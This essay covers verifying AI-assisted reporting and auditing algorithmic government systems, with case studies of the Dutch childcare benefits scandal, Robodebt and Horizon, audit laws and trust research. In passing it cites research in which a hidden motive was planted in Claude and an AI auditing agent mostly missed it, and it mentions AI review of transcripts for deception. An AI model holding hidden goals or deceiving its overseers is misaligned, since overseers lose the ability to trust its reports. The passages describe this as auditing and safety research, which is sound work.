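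Reporters have for years used simpler AI to sort documents. CNTI describes how *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used machine learning to narrow more than 100,000 documents about doctors' discipline to about 6,000 likely cases of sexual misconduct, which reporters could then read. The program was useful even if it made many mistakes, because nobody had to rely on it to decide whether a doctor had done anything wrong.

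A summary is riskier, since the reader can't see what it leaves out. In 2025 Hilke Schellmann and colleagues tested four chatbots on local government meetings for the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The short summaries were generally good, with almost no invented facts. The long ones contained only about half of the facts in the human-written versions. Newer models may do better, and a reporter can easily check by repeating the test with a meeting they attended.

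In 2025 a software engineer from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, built an AI tool to decide which US Department of Veterans Affairs contracts were "munchable", meaning that the department could cancel them. The engineer had no background in health care or procurement and finished the first version on the second day of the job, according to GIJN. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the tool read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000, and anyone who sorted the list by value would have noticed the error.

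Auditing tools vary in how much they require of a lay person. Aequitas, developed at the University of Chicago, calculates error rates for different groups from a table of predictions and outcomes, as ProPublica did for COMPAS. The user still has to decide which rate matters. Neuronpedia, a website, lets anyone browse the features that researchers have found in some open-weight models and see what happens when a feature is strengthened. It is a good way to learn what interpretability research involves, but it won't explain the model behind Ana's letter, which isn't on the site. Even for the models on the site, the feature labels are only interpretations.

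Before uploading anything, a reporter should consider who will receive it. A leaked file or material under a protective order may not belong on a chatbot company's servers, especially if the story is about that company. Running an open-weight model on the newsroom's own computer keeps the material in-house, but the model is usually weaker and someone has to install it.

### Who checks the assistant?

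If a reporter can't check the benefits office's model and asks a chatbot to do it, she may not be able to check the chatbot's work either, and would then have to trust two systems instead of one.

Asking a second model from a different company catches careless errors, and disagreement between the two is a useful warning. Their agreement is only weak reassurance, because both may make the same mistakes. Suppose the contracts contain 200 relevant clauses and each model misses 20. If the misses are unrelated, both models will overlook only about two of the same clauses. If half of each model's misses come from awkward wording that confuses both, they will overlook about ten of the same clauses, and their agreement will make the result look complete. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions,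 when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Checking a sample by hand is better, provided the sample includes what the model rejected. Suppose the reporter has 20,000 pages of the office's emails and the chatbot marks 400 as discussing the threshold for investigations. She reads 100 of these and finds that 90 do, so the chatbot has found about 360 relevant pages. To check the other 19,600, she reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. By the rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials, up to about 1 percent could still be relevant, or 196 pages, so the chatbot may have missed more than a third of the relevant material.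 This hardly matters if she wants a few good emails to quote, but she can't write that officials "never discussed" something.

The reporter can also plant cases whose answers she knows. If she adds 50 relevant pages and the chatbot finds 45, its success rate on similar pages is probably between 78 and 97 percent. But pages she writes herself may differ from real ones. She will probably use the word "threshold", while a real official might write "the usual cut-off", so it is safer to plant real pages that she found by reading. For a statistical analysis, she could alter a copy of the data so that the office flags 50 more women, and see whether the chatbot notices. If researchers had not planted the hidden motive in Claude, they could not have known that their AI agent usually missed it, or that a clean report from the agent would be very weak evidence that no such motive existed.

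These checks work because it is often easier to verify an answer than to find it. A lay person can look up a quotation on the page the chatbot cites, or run a program on ten invented claims and compare its output with results she has worked out by hand. But the hand calculation catches only mistakes in the program, not in the method. It would have missed ProPublica's error about which people to keep in the file, although an assistant might have caught that if someone had asked it for objections to the method.

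Non-experts can't check some conclusions this way. If an AI agent reads thousands of another agent's transcripts and reports no sign of deception, a lay reviewer can check the passages it quotes but not its judgement of the rest. METR's researchers, who were experts, also had trouble checking their AI analysts. Here the reporter needs a person who has done this kind of work, and the assistant can reduce the time that person has to spend. An independent statistician who is too busy to analyse 20,000 pages may still agree to read two pages on how the reporter analysed them.

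## Does outside checking bring accountability and well-placed trust?

Suppose a reporter proves that Ana's benefits office wrongly accuses thousands of people of fraud. The office may correct the mistake, deny the finding, or admit it and keep collecting money from the people it accused. In three of the best-documented scandals over government software, officials carried on for years after outsiders had found the fault.

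| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt (Australia) | Horizon (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Over 40,000 parents officially recognised, possibly half of them wrongly | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | About 1,000 people convicted, and some 10,000 eligible for redress |
| Duration | About 2005 to 2019 | 2015 to 2019 | 1999 to 2015 (prosecutions) |
| Who uncovered it | Parents, their lawyer, the ombudsman, reporters, two MPs | Recipients, volunteers, a tribunal member, legal aid lawyers | Subpostmasters, reporters, forensic accountants |
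| Learned model? | Yes, as one part of the process | No, simple arithmetic | No, ordinary accounting software |
| What changed | The government resigned and pays compensation | The government stopped, repaid the money and paid compensation | Courts and Parliament quashed convictions, and the state pays compensation |

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority accused parents of childcare benefit fraud, often over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It then demanded back the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a machine-learning model helped choose which applications staff would check, and not being Dutch could raise an applicant's risk score.

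How much parents had to repay depended on an all-or-nothing reading of the law, not on the model. The highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. A fraud team also investigated whole childminding agencies and treated their customers as suspects. A reporter with full access to the model could have exposed its use of nationality, but would have missed much of what ruined the families.

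Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed that many parents in trouble had used the same agency. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017. Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pursued the case. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote a memo in 2017 saying that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on her memo. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

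Palmen is now the minister responsible for redress, which is going slowly. A foundation that handles claims for additional damage completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). By October the government expected to miss the target, and Palmen put the cost of a year's delay at about €200 million (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026). Some families also lost their children to foster care, and the promised review of all those removals is on hold (EenVandaag, *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*, 2026). In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti have since raised the ruling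 in parliament (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

The number of victims is disputed. The newspaper *NRC* reported in June 2026 that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each of them €30,000 or more. The evidence, summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), came from seven people close to the assessments and from internal emails and memos. Senior officials had ignored warnings about this too, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims.

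### Robodebt

Simple arithmetic is enough to explain the fault in Robodebt. Australian benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals. The government divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Spread over the whole year, that income averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat the person as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight of unemployment without declaring it. It would then send a letter asking the person to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

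Anyone who received such a letter could work out what was wrong, and from late 2016 volunteers collected hundreds of cases under the name #NotMyDebt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero, which made her case largely pointless. It did not concede in court that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

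A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, condemned the scheme in 2023 and uncovered documents that led lawyers to reopen an earlier settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. People who help such inquiries may still suffer for it. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports that a staff member at the benefits agency alleges it mistreated her for taking part in the commission.

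### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the accounting software Fujitsu supplied for British post office branches, sometimes showed that money was missing when none was. The Post Office made subpostmasters, who ran the branches, pay the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft and false accounting.

The trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The Post Office hired forensic accountants in 2012, then ended their work in 2015 after they criticised it. The decisive step was a lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates. In December 2019 the High Court, relying partly on Fujitsu's log of known errors, found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Post Office had been reluctant to disclose the log.

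Many convictions stood until a television drama made the case famous in January 2024. Within five months, Parliament passed a law quashing them in bulk. The law left out about 100 benefits fraud prosecutions brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which was still slowly reviewing them in July 2026 (Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews*, 2026). Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, calls the compensation process slow and adversarial. In June MPs were still pressing ministers to clear the remaining claims by the end of the year (Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*).

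English law made Horizon harder to challenge. A 1984 act required anyone who relied on a computer record in court to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament abolished this requirement in 1999. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) explains that courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

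To rebut the presumption, a defendant needs evidence of a fault, but that evidence is usually in the owner's error logs, which the defendant can't see. People who must prove a model's bias before they can examine it have the same problem. Before her trial in 2010, the subpostmaster Seema Misra repeatedly asked for records of Horizon's errors and did not get what she needed. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The presumption wasn't the only cause of her conviction, because prosecutors already had a duty to disclose evidence that helped the defence.

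The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In September 2026 the government still listed the consultation as closed, with no outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that replacing it could overwhelm the courts if every device had to be proved reliable, because computer evidence features in cases from complex fraud trials to mass prosecutions for driving offences.

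The rule is even harder to apply to learned models. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, by a group of academics, argues that both the 1984 rule and the presumption are outdated for systems whose outputs are only probabilities. A facial recognition program can run exactly as its developers intended and pick the wrong man. A court that asks only whether the computer was "operating correctly" would miss this error, so it should also ask how often such matches are wrong.

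### Seeing a fault and being able to stop it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. The first is that transparency can be disconnected from power. Disclosure is meant to shame an institution or give people grounds to act, but a shameless institution can ignore it, and people may have no way to act on it. Transparency can also harm people, overwhelm them with material and leave them to find the fault themselves. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system, including its staff, rules and institutions, instead of only the algorithm.

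Robodebt is the strongest evidence for their view. Nobody needed the source code to find the fault, because it was visible in the letters. Yet the government continued for more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling. The High Court gave its judgment on Horizon more than ten years after *Computer Weekly*'s article. The Dutch case supports the advice to look across the system, since the repayment rule and the court that upheld it were outside the model.

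The cases also show that evidence can be essential once somebody has the power to use it. The subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's log to win. A judge had to order its disclosure and make the findings binding, but would have had much less evidence without the log. This is consistent with Ananny and Crawford's argument that disclosure shouldn't be treated as sufficient, which all three scandals support.

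Exposing a harm sometimes gets it corrected quickly. In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school leavers' exams, England's exam regulator used a formula to adjust the grades their teachers had predicted. The formula lowered almost 40 percent of the predicted grades, and the government abandoned the results four days after students received them. The regulator had published a long technical report, but the protests began when students compared their grades with their teachers' predictions. Everyone learned of the harm on the same morning, university places were at stake, and the government could use the teachers' grades instead. Robodebt's letters, by contrast, reached people one at a time, and many recipients assumed the mistake was their own.

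*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* found similar influences in 43 disputes, including how tangible the harm was, whether people formed coalitions, whether the institution had an alternative and whether anyone could enforce a ruling. Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, has ignored European fines because it has no office or assets there. The study also found that institutions resist by denying responsibility or harm, restricting complaints, defending the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, or delaying and making small concessions. Masterton's cancelled debt looks like one of these concessions. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so the study can't show how often ordinary complaints succeed. Their advice to keep up the pressure after a victory seems right, given how long redress has taken in all three scandals.

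### Can required audits do the job?

Lawmakers can try to avoid this dependence on scandals by requiring regular audits. An auditor inside the company may see data that no reporter could get. But audit requirements have had disappointing results so far, for reasons that vary by place.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to software that substantially helps employers choose candidates. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year and must publish a summary of the audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, which the law also requires.

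*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes this as fewer than 5 percent of covered employers. That overstates the finding, because the students couldn't tell which of the 391 employers used a tool the law covers. The law lets employers decide this themselves, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The city has not made up for this. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

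A published audit may also miss discrimination. The main figure is the impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two kinds of job:

| | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10 of 100 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Care work | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Total | 160 of 400 (40%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

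The total makes the tool look slightly better for women, because most of them applied for jobs with a high selection rate. In engineering, women are half as likely as men to be selected. An auditor who calculates only the total will follow the method correctly but miss this disparity.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest platforms, which choose and pay their own auditors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. Under the Act, platforms must not show users advertising based on profiling when they know "with reasonable certainty" that those users are under 18. YouTube's auditors reported confirming that it could tell children from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no method or figure. For Facebook and Instagram, Meta's auditors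 took reasonable certainty to mean the age that users state, so a twelve-year-old who claims to be 20 would pass as an adult. TikTok's auditors gave no opinion on its broader duty to protect minors, because the European Commission was already investigating.

TikTok's auditors also admitted that they could not verify whether its recommendation settings had worked throughout the year, and they gave TikTok a negative conclusion on that point. Other platforms received positive conclusions from auditors who gave less detail about their tests. This is a bad incentive, because a platform can look worse when its auditors are open about what they could not check. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the audits, and confidential annexes may contain more testing. The researchers recommend that auditors simulate users and observe what the platform shows them, as journalists already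 do with fake accounts.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit that had technical depth. In 2019 and 2020 their organisation, Eticas, examined a Latin American government's model for identifying children at risk. The model used 280 facts about each child and family, and its dataset covered 3.9 million children. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a measure of how well it ranked children by risk. That score is less impressive than it sounds because the model was meant to predict a rare event, entry into a programme that separates children from their families, which happened to about 3 in 1,000 children.

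Among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated. The model flagged the 5 percent it rated riskiest, or 5,000 children, and caught 73 percent of the cases. So it would find 219 children, miss 81 and flag about 4,780 others who were not separated. A caseworker who heard "94 percent" might ignore an unflagged child without good reason. The auditors also found that the developers had chosen to predict separation because it was the easiest outcome to predict, although many abused children never enter such a programme. The model scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data included none.

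Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. The auditors have now described the report without naming the country, and they assume the system is still running. Their audit of a system that matches job seekers to vacancies also remains unpublished. They count fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of working systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia over ten years, although researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Eticas recommends that funders pay for more audits, which would benefit Eticas itself, but the case for deciding on publication before anyone knows the findings is strong regardless.

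An arrangement in Buenos Aires worked better. Two civil society groups challenged the city's facial recognition system, which the law allowed only for finding listed fugitives. Experts who examined it on a court's orders in 2022 found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. Outsiders had raised the suspicion, and the court's involvement meant that experts could test it and the city could not suppress the result. Professional audits can deepen outside scrutiny, but they can't replace it while the audited party controls their scope or publication.

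### A right to test one's own decision

Ana could not learn from any of these audits whether her own refusal was correct. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes "evidentiary rights" that would let people test a decision without suing first. After a harmful decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access to a protected copy of the version of the system that made it. They could change facts in their record up to 50 times and see the new scores, but they could not see the weights or training data.

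In Stewart's example, an automated hiring screen gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This wouldn't automatically get her the job, but the employer would have to justify the difference in an appeal. The reason might be innocent, since the new date also implies twenty fewer years of experience, and the job may not suit someone very senior.

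The right would improve on the counterfactual explanations that the EU's Court of Justice has suggested, because Maria would choose what to change and the employer couldn't pick a convenient example. An employer could still cheat by making the copy behave better than the real system, as carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart suggests surprise inspections and penalties for this. Only licensed representatives could test fraud detection systems, so Ana would need one to run the tests for her.

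To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 19 countries, of which 120 had ended. Stewart counted a court victory, an official finding against the owner or a settlement of at least $50,000 as a success.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

People with access to evidence succeeded in 92 to 94 percent of cases, whether the owner's explanation was good, partial or missing. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

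These figures don't show that access helps challengers win. Stewart writes that the pattern "almost certainly reflects selection effects" and claims only a correlation. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may grant access more readily when a claim looks strong, and people may drop a case when the evidence turns out to be harmless. The measure of access is also partly a measure of how good the case was, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim and no access if their claims stayed general. One person did all the coding, only 11 of the cases without access had ended, and two of the paper's tables give slightly different numbers of failures.

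The better argument for the proposal is that it's unfair for people to lose a case because they couldn't get evidence. But evidence isn't enough when the law gives no remedy. Stewart counts six suits against online platforms in which the challengers had examined the algorithms in detail. They lost all six, which Stewart attributes to a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

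### How far people trust AI

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. Trust was higher in emerging economies (57 percent) than in advanced ones (39 percent). In 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, people had become less trusting and more worried even as they used AI more. In the US, the Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned.

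"AI" in these questions covers everything from spam filters to benefit decisions, so the figures are weak evidence of how much people trust a particular system, and they don't show whether that trust is justified. In the Melbourne survey, two-thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without checking it, so people who tell a pollster they distrust AI may still follow its suggestions.

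### Does openness raise trust?

Experiments have had mixed results. For *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec tested 103 students in an online course where classmates graded essays and software adjusted the grades. Some students saw only their final grade, some also read how the adjustment worked, and some got both that explanation and their original grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they had read how it worked. Showing them the original grades too removed that benefit. Students who were satisfied with their grades trusted the process about equally in all three groups.

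Explanations can also raise trust in bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions with help from an AI model that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People's final answers were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the model's confidence.

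For *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They showed law students different explanations of this same model and asked whether they would trust it. Students whose explanation replaced race and gender with acceptable factors linked to them were almost ten times as likely to trust the model as students whose explanation revealed that it used race and gender.

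Disclosing AI use tends to lower trust. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma*. In one, students trusted a professor about 16 percent less if he disclosed using AI for grading. Trust fell about 18 percent for a company that disclosed AI use in its advertising, and 20 percent for a graphic designer who disclosed it. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found a smaller effect in an experiment with 1,483 Americans, who trusted a news organisation about half a point less on an 11-point scale when it labelled its articles as AI-generated. Listing the articles' sources largely removed this effect.

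### Trust and trustworthiness

These results are puzzling only if the aim is more trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that the aim should instead be for people to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. Trust is an attitude towards someone, while trustworthiness is whether that person is in fact honest, competent and reliable. Institutions can't create well-placed trust by asking for it, but they can provide evidence that people are able to check.

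By this standard, the law students who saw the honest explanation did better, although they trusted the model far less. English courts presumed Horizon reliable when it wasn't, and more suspicion would have kept innocent people out of prison. Distrust can be misplaced too. A patient who refuses a good screening test because it uses AI may die of a cancer the test would have found.

The same goes for officials. Suppose the software at Ana's benefits office gets 20 of every 100 claims wrong, and a careful official catches 12 of those mistakes. The office then adds a confident explanation to every score. The official likes the software better, checks less and catches only 6. A staff survey would show an increase in trust, but the number of claimants with a wrong decision would rise from 8 to 14 per 100.

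A company or agency that cares only about its reputation has a reason to stay silent, since disclosure reduces trust in it. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI. Suppose that admitting a fault lowers public trust in an agency by 10 points and exposure by a reporter lowers it by 20. Staying silent then loses the agency less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in two. Reporters, courts and independent auditors can raise that chance, and so make honesty the safer choice even for an agency they never investigate.
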